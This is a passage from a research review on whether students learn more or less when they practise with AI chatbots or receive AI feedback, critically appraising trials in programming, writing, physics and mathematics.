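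By the end of the course, however, questions about concepts and code were also associated with lower grades. This is probably because pupils who found the course hard kept asking questions of every kind, which could hide any benefit of asking for explanations. Pupils who had programmed before used the chatbot less, and interviews suggested that they needed less help. Similarly, in the first of Lehmann's laboratory experiments, the six students who never used the AI they had access to improved by 7.8 questions, compared with 5.4 for the AI group as a whole.

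In *Unpacking Vibe Coding*, Rinja, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) analysed 19,418 turns of conversation between 110 undergraduates and an AI that wrote code with them. Top performers asked questions and explored, and the AI answered much as a tutor would, while low performers delegated tasks and got finished solutions. The much larger data set makes this pattern more reliable, but it still doesn't show whether delegating caused the low performance.

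Park and colleagues followed a course in which students wrote about research papers, so there was no single right answer to copy. The 68 students wrote a summary or discussion points each week and could use any AI tool if they reported it. They then did the same kind of task unaided in three midterms. Only 23 reported using AI. The researchers divided this use into student-driven support (such as having the AI correct a draft), AI-driven support (such as having it write the answer), and help with understanding the paper.

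| Midterm | Students who had reported AI use | Students who had not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.2% | 79.6% |
| 2 | 70.6% | 74.7% |
| 3 | 80.5% | 82.2% |

Only the gap on the first midterm was statistically significant. Among the users, students who mostly brought their own drafts and ideas did better on the first midterm than those who mostly had the AI produce text, but this gap also closed. The seven heaviest users, who used AI for at least half of their assignments, scored 7 to 8 points below the lighter users throughout.

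Park and colleagues think many students learned from the first exam how to use AI without hurting their results. That is possible, but they didn't measure students' ability before the course, and the students who used AI may have been weaker readers who caught up with practice. Students also had to hand in their prompts and the AI's output, which may have discouraged some from reporting that they used AI. The scores of one student who used AI only for summaries fell from 65% to 48% to 38%, while two students who increasingly had it write whole answers improved markedly between the first and second midterms and then slipped a little.

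### Teaching students to ask better

If students learn less because of how they ask, changing their requests should help. Van der Velden tried this after his midterm by showing the class what kinds of question they had been asking, then going through each pupil's messages in a short private talk. Executive messages fell from 56% to 29% among the weaker pupils and from 15% to 3% among the stronger ones. The average grade rose from 7.27 to 7.88, but he had no comparison class and the two exams covered different material.

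Kumar and colleagues randomly assigned students in a third-year database course in early 2023 to different kinds of guidance on using a chatbot. The chatbot used GPT-3 and was instructed never to give the solution. Before using it, students might get a list of tips, examples of good conversations, an exercise in planning their first question, or an instruction to solve a problem alone and then refine the answer with the AI. They could get any combination of the four, or none. The researchers treated the results as exploratory because they had too few students to test every combination properly.

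In the class, 28% of first messages copied the assignment question word for word. The tips, the examples and the instruction to solve first all reduced this, whereas the planning exercise increased it. Grades changed little, though students told to solve first scored lower on the homework than those without that instruction (56.9 against 61.4 out of 100). The two groups scored about the same in the final exam two weeks later (56.0 against 55.0). In a follow-up with 356 online participants solving school mathematics problems, none of the four kinds of guidance significantly changed scores. Participants had the chatbot while they answered, so that experiment measured practice performance, not learning.

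These attempts gave advice before or between tasks, whereas Jin, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *HelpCoach*, built a tool that intervenes while the student is typing. They first collected messages that 44 undergraduates sent to a chatbot while learning the web framework Vue.js. Fewer than a quarter of the questions were specific, meaning that they named both the knowledge the student needed and the kind of help she wanted, as in a request for an example of how to build an array. A question like "Error?" names neither. Specific questions are not always instrumental help-seeking, because asking for the answer also counts as naming a kind of help.

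HelpCoach rates each question with up to three stars. If a question is vague, it offers an optional template with suggested topics and kinds of help. It stops interrupting once the student's questions are specific. For the experiment, Jin and colleagues also adjusted the chatbot, GPT-5.4-mini, to give only the help students requested. In an earlier check, only 31% of its replies to specific questions contained just the kind of help the student wanted. The adjustment raised this to 61%, so even a well-phrased request for a hint often brought extra help.

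All forty students received training in asking specific questions. Half then worked with HelpCoach and half with the ordinary chat window. On the second task, 65% of the first drafts in the HelpCoach group were specific, compared with 34% in the other group. Both groups improved on a six-question knowledge test straight afterwards, with no significant difference between them. A week later, the HelpCoach group was still 1.9 questions above its starting score, compared with 0.3 for the other group (d = 1.10).

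This is the best evidence so far that better questions lead to more lasting learning, but it comes from one small experiment. Only 17 of the 20 HelpCoach students and 13 of the 20 chatbot students came back after a week, and those who returned may have differed from those who did not. The students answered the same six questions three times. The chatbot students also started half a question higher, which left them less room to improve. On a third task without the tool, students who had used HelpCoach still asked more specific questions (44% against 32%), but with so few students left, the difference was not statistically significant.

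## Does AI feedback on students' own work help them learn?

Feedback that appears after a student submits her work does not require her to ask for help or to ask a good question. Most of the trials are in programming, because many programming courses already use software to check submissions, and a few are in writing and physics. Some control groups received nothing, while others kept a fairly rich set of automatic messages, which leaves less room for AI comments to help. A better second draft written with the comment still on the screen is only practice performance, so students' later work without the comment is better evidence of learning.

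### From one essay to the next

Meyer, Jansen and colleagues (2024), in *Using LLMs to bring evidence-based feedback into the classroom*, ran a randomised trial with 459 upper-secondary students who were learning English as a foreign language. Each student wrote an argumentative essay. One group revised it using comments from GPT-3.5, while the control group got only a general instruction to revise. Both groups then wrote an essay on a new topic. An algorithm trained on expert-rated essays scored all the texts. Chen and colleagues' summary of the trial reports that the algorithm's scores agreed well with those of human experts (kappa 0.76).

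The AI comments improved the revised essays by d = 0.19, less than half the average of about 0.4 in older controlled studies of feedback. When students wrote on a new topic, the difference was 0.13, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). Based on that p-value, the plausible range for the true effect on new essays runs from a slight loss (about −0.1) to a gain of about 0.35, so it is unclear whether the improvement carried over. One round of comments on one essay may also be too little to change how someone writes.

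Students rated the comments as much more useful than the control group rated its instruction (d = 1.19), and they reported more motivation for future writing (d = 0.36). A specific comment will almost always seem more useful than "please revise", but the gap in ratings was about six times the gap in scores on the revised essays. A school that judges AI feedback by student satisfaction will probably overrate it.

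### Programming exercises after the comments stop

A missing semicolon can stop a program from running. The compiler, which translates code into instructions for the computer, rejects the program with a terse message such as "; expected", and beginners often do not know what to do next. Maciej Pankiewicz and Ryan Baker, who earlier led the classroom observations of gaming in Cognitive Tutors, have run several trials of AI comments that explain such errors. The treatment group gets the comments for only part of the work, while the control group gets only the software's normal messages throughout.

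Pankiewicz and Baker (2023), in *Large Language Models (GPT) for automating feedback on programming assignments*, randomly assigned 132 second-semester students to an AI-feedback group or a control group. The AI-feedback group received GPT-3.5's comments on faulty submissions for 38 of 46 exercises, and its submissions to those exercises succeeded slightly more often than the control group's. Neither group received AI comments on the other eight exercises, which were slightly harder and combined concepts from earlier ones. There, the AI-feedback group did worse than the control group for the first six attempts and caught up at the seventh, which Pankiewicz and Baker see as a possible sign of over-reliance. But it also needed about six minutes less to solve those exercises.

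According to the logs, students with AI comments relied on them as an easier alternative to reading test results. When a program failed a test, students could click to see the input and the expected result. The typical student in the control group did this for 71% of her incorrect submissions, compared with 32% for the typical student with AI comments. Once the comments disappeared, those students looked at failed tests about as often as the control group (77% against 67%, a difference that was not statistically significant). They had not lost the habit, though this last comparison includes only 48 students.

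*Impact of LLM Feedback on Learner Persistence in Programming* (Zhou, Pankiewicz and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest trial in the series, with 257 first-semester students and 141 exercises in 14 modules. In the first half of each module (72 exercises in total), all students got the compiler's own messages, automatic test results and a score, and 129 of them also got GPT-4's comments on compiler errors. In the second half (69 exercises in total), nobody got AI comments.

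Each comment explained the error, suggested a fix and stated the underlying rule. Zhou and colleagues describe this as guidance without explicit corrections, but the sample comment in their prompt tells the student to add a semicolon at the end of a particular line. For such a small error, that is close to a bottom-out hint.

The table shows the difference between the two groups, adjusted for pre-test scores. A positive number means the group with AI comments had the higher figure.

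| Measure | AI comments on (72 exercises) | AI comments off (69 exercises) |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the last submission (0 to 1) | +0.029 (p = 0.04) | +0.016 (p = 0.40) |
| Share of exercises solved | +0.028 (p = 0.06) | +0.016 (p = 0.32) |
| Share with a break of two hours or more | −0.035 (p = 0.05) | −0.012 (p = 0.54) |
| Share with seven or more attempts and no solution | −0.025 (p = 0.03) | +0.019 (p = 0.20) |

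The benefits were small even while students were receiving comments, partly because students solved most of the exercises anyway. They were somewhat larger on the hardest exercises, where the last score was 0.059 higher. Almost no benefit remained after the comments stopped. Zhou and colleagues compared the groups on eight measures, for all the exercises and again for the hard ones, and found one significant difference. Students who had received comments were less likely to spend unusually long on hard exercises. One significant result in sixteen comparisons is about what chance would produce.

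The students who lost the comments did no worse than those who had never had them, so the trial gives no sign of harm either. The trial was also a weak test of learning, because the exercises were optional and the comments covered only compiler errors, which affected fewer than 10% of submissions. A student whose program ran but gave the wrong answer received no AI comment.

A more favourable paper, Pankiewicz and Baker (2024), *Navigating Compiler Errors with AI Assistance*, appears to draw on the same course but covers only its 97 novices, 61 of whom submitted any work. It compares how often students made the six most common compiler errors. Results were mixed while the comments were on, but after they stopped, the students who had received them made five of the six errors less often than the control group. The exception was an error in converting one type of data into another, which takes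 more understanding to fix than a missing bracket. These comparisons come from charts without significance tests, so the results for all 257 students deserve more weight.

Pankiewicz and Baker later ran a trial, summarised by Chen and colleagues, in which 248 students took a pre-test and, two months later, a post-test without AI comments. Students who had received GPT-4o's comments in between finished the post-test in 27 minutes, against 33 for the control group (p = 0.007), but the two groups' scores did not differ significantly. In the 2023 trial, students who had received comments also finished faster once they no longer had them, but this did not happen in the trial by Zhou and colleagues. The comments may have taught students to fix routine errors quickly without helping them solve more problems.

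AI explanations do not always save students time, even while students have access to them. Santos and Becker (2024) asked 106 students to repair six faulty programs and compared error messages from GPT-4 with the compiler's messages and with explanations written by people. Students repaired the code faster with GPT-4's messages than with the compiler's on only one of the six programs. The explanations written by people did better than both.

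### Longer comments and worse next attempts

Researchers at Aalto University in Finland studied AI comments in an online web-development course (Mihaylova, Logacheva and colleagues, 2026, *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance*). For a given exercise, software randomly chose what a student would see after a wrong submission: up to three problems with advice on each, one problem with advice, up to three problems without advice, or no AI comment. GPT-4o wrote the comments, and all students saw the results of the automatic tests.

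All three kinds of comment helped students reach a correct solution sooner. The time fell by 11% to 19%, with the largest drop for comments on a single problem, and the number of attempts fell by 9% to 18%. The analysis includes only exercises that students solved within 30 minutes, so it leaves out students who gave up.

The follow-up, *It's Complicated* (Mihaylova, Hellas and colleagues, 2026), covers September 2025 to June 2026, when the course used o3-mini, then GPT-5-mini and then GPT-5.5. In autumn 2025, the software still assigned comments partly at random. Compared with students who got no comment, the odds of being right on the next try were about 30% higher for students who got a comment on a single problem and 50% higher for those who got a list of problems without advice. However, the comparison was only partly random, because the students without comments included some who had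 submitted work while the AI feedback was unavailable.

The researchers then looked at the length of the comments on 4,437 wrong first submissions. For every extra 205 characters, or roughly 35 words, the odds of a correct next submission were about half as high. A student with a 60% chance of success after a shorter comment would have about a 42% chance after the longer one. Longer comments were also associated with 21% more remaining attempts and a 25% longer wait before the next submission. The text's reading difficulty mattered much less.

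The data cannot show that short comments work better, because the model wrote each comment after reading the student's code. A student who has mistyped a variable name might get two sentences, while one who has misunderstood how a web page exchanges data with a database might get three paragraphs. The second student is more likely to fail on her next try, however long the comment is. The analysis allowed for differences between students and between exercises, but it had no measure of how badly wrong each program was. Nobody recorded whether students read the comments. To find out whether length itself matters, researchers would have to give randomly chosen students a shorter version of the comment on the same mistake.

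The same problem affects the course's final project. In early 2026, students who had received AI comments on ordinary exercises in one part of the course solved 95.6% of that part's project steps, compared with 98.1% where they had received none. Mihaylova and colleagues consider it plausible that this gap reflects which students received comments, rather than harm from the feedback, though they cannot confirm this from their data. The software commented only on wrong answers, so it mostly reached students who made mistakes, and from January 2026 students also had to opt in. The students who eventually received comments already needed more attempts on project steps they had begun before their first comment (a median of 1.5 against 1.0).

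In *A Classroom Study of LLM-generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming*, Heickal and Lan (2026) gave 215 students in a Python course written AI hints, AI-generated test cases that their program failed, or no AI feedback. Students who got written hints completed more exercises. Heickal and Lan randomised the kind of feedback, but it appeared only after wrong submissions, so they treat their results as associations. They did not test retention or performance on new problems.

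### Physics homework on paper

*How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports two five-week trials at a high school in southwest China. It analysed 387 pupils, 121 in the first trial and 266 in the second, and measured results on the school's ordinary final exams. The school banned smart devices in classrooms, so pupils handed in their work on paper, received printed feedback and could not get answers on demand.

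In the first trial, all pupils reported which physics homework questions they had got wrong. The control group received nothing back, while two other groups received those questions again two and seven days later. One of these groups got three booklets, containing the questions, AI hints and the workbook's answers, with instructions to try each question first, then read the hint, and look at the answer only as a last resort. The hints pointed to the relevant concepts and suggested a direction, without giving formulas or results. The other group got the questions and the workbook's answers but no hints.

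In the second trial, a semester later, pupils decided whether to ask for help. One group chose both the question and the kind of help, which could be a hint, an explanation of a concept or more practice problems. In another group, pupils chose the question and an algorithm chose the kind of help. Both groups got the AI's reply the next day. The control group received a notebook without any physics material.

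The table shows the difference between each group's exam results and those of its own control group, in standard deviations. Dai and colleagues sorted pupils into thirds by their scores on their previous exam. An asterisk marks a statistically significant effect (p < 0.05).

| Pupils | Mistakes again, AI hints and answers | Mistakes again, answers only | AI help, pupil chose the kind | AI help, algorithm chose the kind |
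|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Top third | 0.11 | −0.04 | 0.38* | 0.31 |
| Middle third | 0.10 | −0.54* | −0.03 | 0.11 |
| Bottom third | 0.67* | 0.74 | −0.20 | −0.02 |

None of the four treatments had a significant effect on pupils as a whole. Among the weakest pupils, those who got AI hints gained 0.67 compared with the control group, a result Dai and colleagues emphasise, but those given a treatment without AI hints gained 0.74, just short of significance (p = 0.051). The benefit probably came from retrying their own mistakes with some kind of solution at hand, and the AI hints added nothing measurable.

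The hints themselves seem to have mattered only for the middle third, where pupils with hints did significantly better than pupils with answers alone. That result compares just 14 pupils with hints and 10 without. It is also hard to see why workbook answers would set average pupils back by half a standard deviation while helping weak ones so much. With such small groups and several subgroup comparisons, some of these effects are probably due to chance.

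Fewer than half of the pupils in the second trial used the help they were offered. The strongest third benefited when they could choose the kind of help, but the weakest third did not. In the laboratory experiments by Lehmann and colleagues, students who already knew more also benefited more from a chatbot. Perhaps weak pupils need to be required to use feedback, and strong pupils do better when they can choose what they need. The two trials fit that idea, but they differed in too many other ways to confirm it.

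Dai and colleagues also asked pupils about their independence as learners. In the second trial, pupils who chose their own help rated themselves lower than the control group did (−0.27), and the drop was larger in the weakest third (−0.38). Pupils whose help the algorithm chose showed no such drop. In the first trial, the strongest third reported less self-regulation after getting their mistakes back with AI hints (−0.48), but also after getting them back with only the workbook's answers (−0.97), so AI was not the only possible cause. These questionnaire answers may reflect how pupils felt about their studying more than what they did. The analyses leave out 39 of the 160 pupils in the first trial and 107 of the 373 in the second because their tests or questionnaires were missing.

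### What happens when the prompts disappear

Darvishi, Khosravi and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of AI assistance on student agency*, took AI help away from students who had become used to it. The 2020 experiment ran on RiPPLE, a platform where students write study materials and review one another's. The AI prompted students to improve reviews that seemed too general or too thin. It did this without a language model, using rules to detect whether a review contained a suggestion, measuring similarity in meaning, and comparing each review with the student's earlier ones.

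All students had these prompts for four weeks. The researchers then randomly assigned the 1,625 students, from ten courses, to four groups for another four weeks. One group kept the prompts, one lost them, one had them replaced with a checklist for monitoring its own reviews, and one had both. In that second period the students wrote 11,243 reviews of 3,573 pieces of study material.

Students who lost the prompts wrote worse reviews than those who kept them, according to Hedrih's (2024) summary, *Students tend to rely on AI rather than learn from it*. The software flagged their reviews for revision more often, and the reviews were shorter, less relevant to the material and more like the students' own earlier ones. But the students did not spend significantly less time on them, so laziness is not an obvious explanation. The checklist made up for some of the loss but was less effective than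 the prompts. Students with both wrote the best reviews on average, though not significantly better than those of students with prompts alone.

Darvishi and colleagues conclude that students tended to rely on the AI rather than learn from it. Their finding that students could not write equally good reviews alone after four weeks of prompts supports this conclusion. However, every student started with the prompts, so the experiment cannot show whether those who lost them kept part of what they had learned, went back to where they started or ended up worse off than if they had never had help. The trial by Zhou and colleagues included a group that never had AI comments, and students who lost the comments ended up at about that group's level.

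The measures also favour the students who kept the prompts. The software prompted students when a review lacked a suggestion or repeated earlier ones, and the researchers then judged quality partly by flags and similarity to earlier reviews. Students warned about a problem before they submit will naturally do better on it. These measures don't show whether the people who wrote the study materials learned more from the prompted reviews.

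### Compared with human feedback

Most of these trials compare AI comments with little or no feedback, but a school may want to know whether AI comments can replace a teacher's. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, gave 274 people problems in statistics and three levels of algebra, and randomly assigned them to hints from ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or a control condition. People learned about as much from ChatGPT's hints as from the tutors'.

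"Equivalent" slightly overstates this result. With about 90 people in each condition, a difference of less than about 0.3 standard deviations would not have been statistically significant, so the experiment could have missed a modest advantage for either side. It also tested help prepared in advance for exercises, so it bears on whether ChatGPT can save hint writers work, not on how ChatGPT compares with a teacher who reads a student's answer and responds to it.

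Studies comparing the quality of AI and human comments disagree, partly because the human commenters differed so much in experience and training. OpenAI's o1 wrote better comments than most of the teaching assistants in the study by Chen and colleagues, who had received only written guidelines. In a 2024 study by Steiss and colleagues, 16 teachers, most with over 15 years' experience of teaching writing, had three hours of training and then commented on 200 school essays. Their comments were slightly better than GPT-3.5's on four of five measures, but GPT-3.5 was better at relating its comments to the marking criteria. Chen and colleagues argue that the average teaching assistant is the fairer comparison because most students get feedback of that kind. Neither study measured whether students learned more from the better comments. The meta-analysis that found an average effect of 0.7 does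 not settle this either, since it cannot separate gains over a teacher's comments from gains over no feedback.

The most useful comparison with expert feedback may be a 2025 trial by Kinder and colleagues, again as Chen and colleagues summarise it. In it, 269 German master's students training to be teachers judged a fictional teacher's recommendation for a pupil and wrote a paragraph justifying their view. One group got GPT-4's comments on their own paragraphs. Everyone in the other group got the same expert-written text, which gave the correct decision and several ways to justify it. All the students then judged a new case, and two people who did not know which group each student was in marked the answers.

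Students who received personal comments justified their decisions slightly better on the new case, but they were no more likely to decide correctly. The kind of feedback accounted for under 2% of the variation in justification quality. These students also wrote noticeably longer answers, which gave them more room for reasons and may explain part of the gain. A single good explanation from experts, the same for everyone, was nearly as effective as the personal comments.

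## Do students who practise with a chatbot do worse without it?

The comments in most of those trials appeared only after a student had submitted something. A chatbot that stays open during practice can give a student the answer before she has tried the exercise. Studies that can establish cause and effect are still scarce. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a Stanford University review (Fesler, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), included 20 such papers on AI in education in March 2026, some of them about tools for teachers. A later update by Walker, Fesler and colleagues includes 52. Stanford SCALE, which publishes the review, reports that only five of the new studies of tools for students took place in American schools, and that there had been none before.

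### A school trial in Turkey

The best-known trial took place at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues describe it in full in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, and the journal PNAS published the study in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, which covered about 15% of the semester's curriculum. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic the class had already met and solved one or more examples on the board. The pupils then worked through practice problems and sat an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems, and the practice and the exam both counted towards the pupils' grades.

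Only the practice period differed between the three groups of classes. The control classes had their notes and textbook and no devices. The other two groups had laptops with a chat window that ran on GPT-4. One version, GPT Base, behaved much like ChatGPT. Its prompt contained the practice problem and directions to act as a tutor, but also to follow the student's instructions carefully. It usually gave an answer to students who asked for one.

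The other version, GPT Tutor, had a much longer prompt containing the correct solution, common mistakes and teachers' advice on how to respond to them. The prompt instructed the model to ask for the pupil's own work before helping, to give as little information as possible at first and never to give the full solution. The model could still supply the next step and confirm a correct answer. In one problem, pupils had to find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The model was supposed to ask a pupil who had not started what she knew about the slopes of parallel lines, and to warn a pupil who gave the slope as 2 that the equation was not yet in the form that shows the slope.

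The table gives average scores out of 100. Each chatbot group's score is the control group's average plus the chatbot's estimated effect, adjusted for pupils' earlier grades.

| Group | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 (+48%) | 26.7 (−17%) |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 (+127%) | 31.7 (no significant difference) |

The 17% loss is only about 5 points out of 100, or 0.2 standard deviations, because the scores were low to begin with. The plausible range is about 1 to 10 points. Still, pupils who had done much better in practice later scored lower than those who had only a textbook. Pupils who used GPT Tutor avoided that loss, but they did not learn measurably more than the control group, although their practice scores had more than doubled.

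### Wrong answers or copied answers?

When Bastani and colleagues asked GPT Base "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right 51% of the time. Its reasoning was faulty in 42% of cases, and it made an arithmetic mistake in 8%. The pupils may therefore have done worse on the exam because the chatbot taught them wrong methods.

The researchers tested whether wrong methods from GPT Base had caused the harm. In that case, because GPT Base failed on some problems far more often than on others, pupils should have done especially badly on exam problems that matched the practice problems where its reasoning often failed. Faulty reasoning lowered practice scores but had no detectable effect on the matching exam problems. Arithmetic mistakes lowered practice scores about as much as faulty reasoning did, although a pupil who follows a solution should find them easier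 to spot. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils were copying. The arithmetic evidence is the weaker part of their case, since a pupil can follow the reasoning in a solution without checking the sums.

The chat logs support the same conclusion. Pupils with GPT Base most often just asked for the answer, and most of their conversations included such a request or a simple restatement of the question. Pupils with GPT Tutor sent more messages, and over the four sessions they increasingly asked for help or offered their own attempts. A more accurate model than GPT-4 would mislead fewer pupils but would also make copying more rewarding during practice.

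The trial was short, and pupils sat each exam at the end of the practice session. It therefore shows that pupils with GPT Base learned less that day, but not whether they caught up later. Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, also points out that the study covered one subject in one school when chatbots were still a novelty.

### Ten minutes of help with fractions

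Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, looked for a similar effect in adults, using a newer model and much less practice. They recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments. In the first, 354 people got 15 fraction problems, starting with ones like 5/6 − 1/3 and getting harder. A randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a panel beside the first 12 problems. The researchers had given the model each solution in advance, so participants could get the answer by typing "answer?". The panel then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. They could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for wrong answers.

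People who had just lost access to the AI solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%. The difference in problems solved is d = −0.45, more than twice the loss in the Turkish trial.

Part of this gap may come from uneven exclusions, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They left out anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, because they wanted only people who could do basic fractions. In the group without AI, this rule removed people who could not. In the AI group, people with the same difficulty could get correct answers from GPT-5 and stay in the analysis. Together, this rule and an attention check removed 26% of the group without AI but only 3% of the AI group.

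The rule could produce a large gap even if the AI had no effect on anyone. Suppose a quarter of each group is weak at fractions and solves 20% of the final problems, while the rest solve 75%. If the rule removes every weak person from the group without AI and none from the AI group, the averages become 75% and about 61%. The AI would then seem to lower scores by 14 points, not far from the 17 in the experiment.

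The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this. Everyone first attempted three easy problems without help, and the researchers excluded those who got none right, about 12% of each group. They also gave the group without AI a panel showing the solutions to those problems, which disappeared when the other group lost the chatbot. People who had lost the AI then solved 71% of the problems, against 77% for the others (d = −0.20, p = 0.02). They skipped 10% of the problems and the others 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore confirmed the drop in unaided scores, at less than half the size found in the first experiment, but not the loss of persistence. Liu and colleagues report that the overall pattern also appeared in the third experiment, on reading comprehension.

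After the second experiment, the people in the AI group reported how they had used the chatbot. The 61% who had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, as the students in the chat-log studies did, so these results don't show that asking for answers harmed people while asking for hints did not.

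The 12% who said they had not used the AI solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the group without AI. Since both had practised in much the same way, those who ignored the AI were probably better at fractions, or more motivated, from the start. Likewise, people who asked the AI for answers may have been weaker or less interested. All the groups had done about equally well on the three easy problems, but such a short, simple test is a poor guide to who will solve harder ones. Liu and colleagues also warn that comparing these groups does not necessarily show cause and effect.

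Most of these adults had learned fractions long before, so the experiments measure how well people work right after losing the AI more than how well they learn something new. Participants' pay did not depend on correct answers, so they had no financial reason to try hard on the last three problems, whereas students in an exam usually have more at stake.

### Gains that lasted a week

Zara Contractor and Germán Reyes of Middlebury College in the United States report gains from AI in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. In spring 2025, they gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words on the topic. One group could use any AI tool and had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, open on the screen. The others could use search engines, Wikipedia and the college library, but no AI. Everyone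 then took a short test without any resources. A week later, they took a longer test and wrote another essay, also unaided, which the researchers had not announced.

Students with AI access scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher on the first test than the other group, which averaged 56.3%. A week later, their advantage was 3.9 points, or 0.21 standard deviations, which fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.068). Their unaided essays were also rated 0.24 standard deviations higher, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.083).

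The effect on the first test fell from 0.28 to 0.15 when Contractor and Reyes excluded students who admitted breaking the rules, and to 0.24 when they excluded only those the supervisors had caught. Nobody broke the rules on the second test a week later, so cheating on that test cannot explain the gain.

The results have also changed between versions of the paper. The July 2026 version reported an immediate gain of 0.27 standard deviations and estimated that about 76% of that gain, measured in percentage points, remained after a week. The October version lowered that estimate to 54%. The July version classified 32% of AI users as having the AI do the work for them. The October version classified 9% this way and put another 27% in a new category for students who did this but also used the AI to help them understand.

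The conclusions about kinds of use are less secure than the main test result. In the October version, students who had the AI do the work submitted much better essays in the first session (+1.50 standard deviations), but the advantage had vanished a week later (−0.14). That group contains only about seven people, and, as in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the students chose for themselves how to use the AI.

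Students with AI worked about as long as those without it, who averaged about 33 minutes, but they spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. Contractor and Reyes think this shift is one reason for the gain. Students with AI did not have to write the whole essay themselves, and many used the time to learn about the topic, often by asking ChatGPT to explain concepts.

Their result is not unusual. Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other experiments on AI and learning and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.08 to 0.29. However, many studies in this field use specially designed tutors, so this average is weak evidence about the effect of an ordinary chatbot.

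### Better homework, similar exams

In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026) studied AI help in a regular Carnegie Mellon University course on writing mathematical proofs. They randomly assigned 75 students to get two AI tools after the first midterm exam and another 78 to get them after the second. One tool was a GPT-4o chatbot, and the other commented on proofs that students had already written. The chatbot's prompt told it to avoid giving final answers or full proof steps, but in one example a student got increasingly direct help by writing "I don't know, tell me" and then "Tell me the answer".

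Students with early access scored 2.56 points higher on the homework in that period, but the groups did not differ significantly on the second midterm, which everyone took without AI. The comparison may understate the effect of AI help, because the course allowed outside resources for homework and some students waiting for access may already have been using ChatGPT. The same students received both tools, so the homework gain cannot be attributed to either one alone.

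After the second midterm, everyone had access. Students who sent the chatbot more messages did worse on the third midterm, by about 3 points per 100 messages, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier scores and students' confidence in their own ability. Use of the tool that required an attempt showed no such pattern. Chen, Judicke and colleagues recommend against using an open-ended chatbot as a tutor. Their evidence is too weak for such a general recommendation, because students chose how much to use each tool, and those who were struggling that month may have used the chatbot more.

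### Traces of AI in ten years of mathematics practice

Trials cannot show how students use AI when nobody has assigned it. Sina Rismanchian and colleagues, in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, tried to infer this from 3.2 million records of students practising on ALEKS, a mathematics platform, between 2015 and 2025. They could not see whether anyone used a chatbot, so they compared two kinds of exercise. Students can paste a word problem into ChatGPT and copy back the answer within seconds, but a graph problem is much harder to delegate because they have to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen. If students were using AI, the time they spent on word problems should have fallen relative to the time they spent on graph problems after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

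The time students spent on each word problem fell by 26.9% among college students and 31.3% among high-school students over eleven quarters. It fell by 9.0% among middle-school students, and the researchers detected no change among ten- and eleven-year-olds, who have less freedom to use AI on their own. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* reports that the average time fell from about four minutes per problem to less than three, probably because some students spent only seconds on each.

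To check whether students were answering faster because they had become more efficient, Rismanchian and colleagues looked at placement tests, which more than 400 American colleges use to decide which mathematics course new students can take. Some students take the tests at a supervised centre and others without supervision. On unsupervised tests, response times on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems, but on supervised tests they did not change. If students had become more efficient at word problems, they should have been faster in both settings.

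The researchers then looked at whether students had learned less. They used placement questions that the software had chosen at random, because it usually adapts questions to each student, which would have distorted the comparison. On supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems after ChatGPT's release. This estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 2% to 44%. A 25% fall in the odds, from 4:1 to 3:1, would lower a student's chance of success from 80% to 75%. FutureEd describes the change as a fall from about 80% to 60%, which would be a much larger drop in the odds.

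On unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer rose by 85%. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use can explain why the results moved in opposite directions. But students may have used AI on unsupervised tests while something else, such as weaker reading skills, made word problems harder on supervised ones. That other cause would have to have started around the time ChatGPT was released, since the gap between the two kinds of problem showed no clear trend before then.

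The study also cannot link students' copying during practice to their later test results, because the practice records and the placement tests come from different groups of students. Its evidence that AI changed how students practise is stronger than its evidence that this change reduced their learning. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, the company that owns ALEKS.

### Why the results differ

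The table compares the randomised trials on the unaided test. A negative number means that students who had practised with AI did worse.

| Trial | Practice with AI | What the others had | Unaided test | Difference (sd) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | School mathematics problems | Notes and textbook | Same session | −0.2 |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | School mathematics problems | Notes and textbook | Same session | 0.0 |
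| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Fractions | Solutions to three easy problems | Straight afterwards | −0.20 |
| Contractor and Reyes | Reading and an essay on a new topic | Search engines, Wikipedia, library | Straight afterwards | +0.28 |
| Contractor and Reyes | Reading and an essay on a new topic | Search engines, Wikipedia, library | A week later | +0.21 |
| Chen, Judicke and colleagues | Proof homework | Usual resources, possibly other AI tools | Next midterm exam | Not significant |

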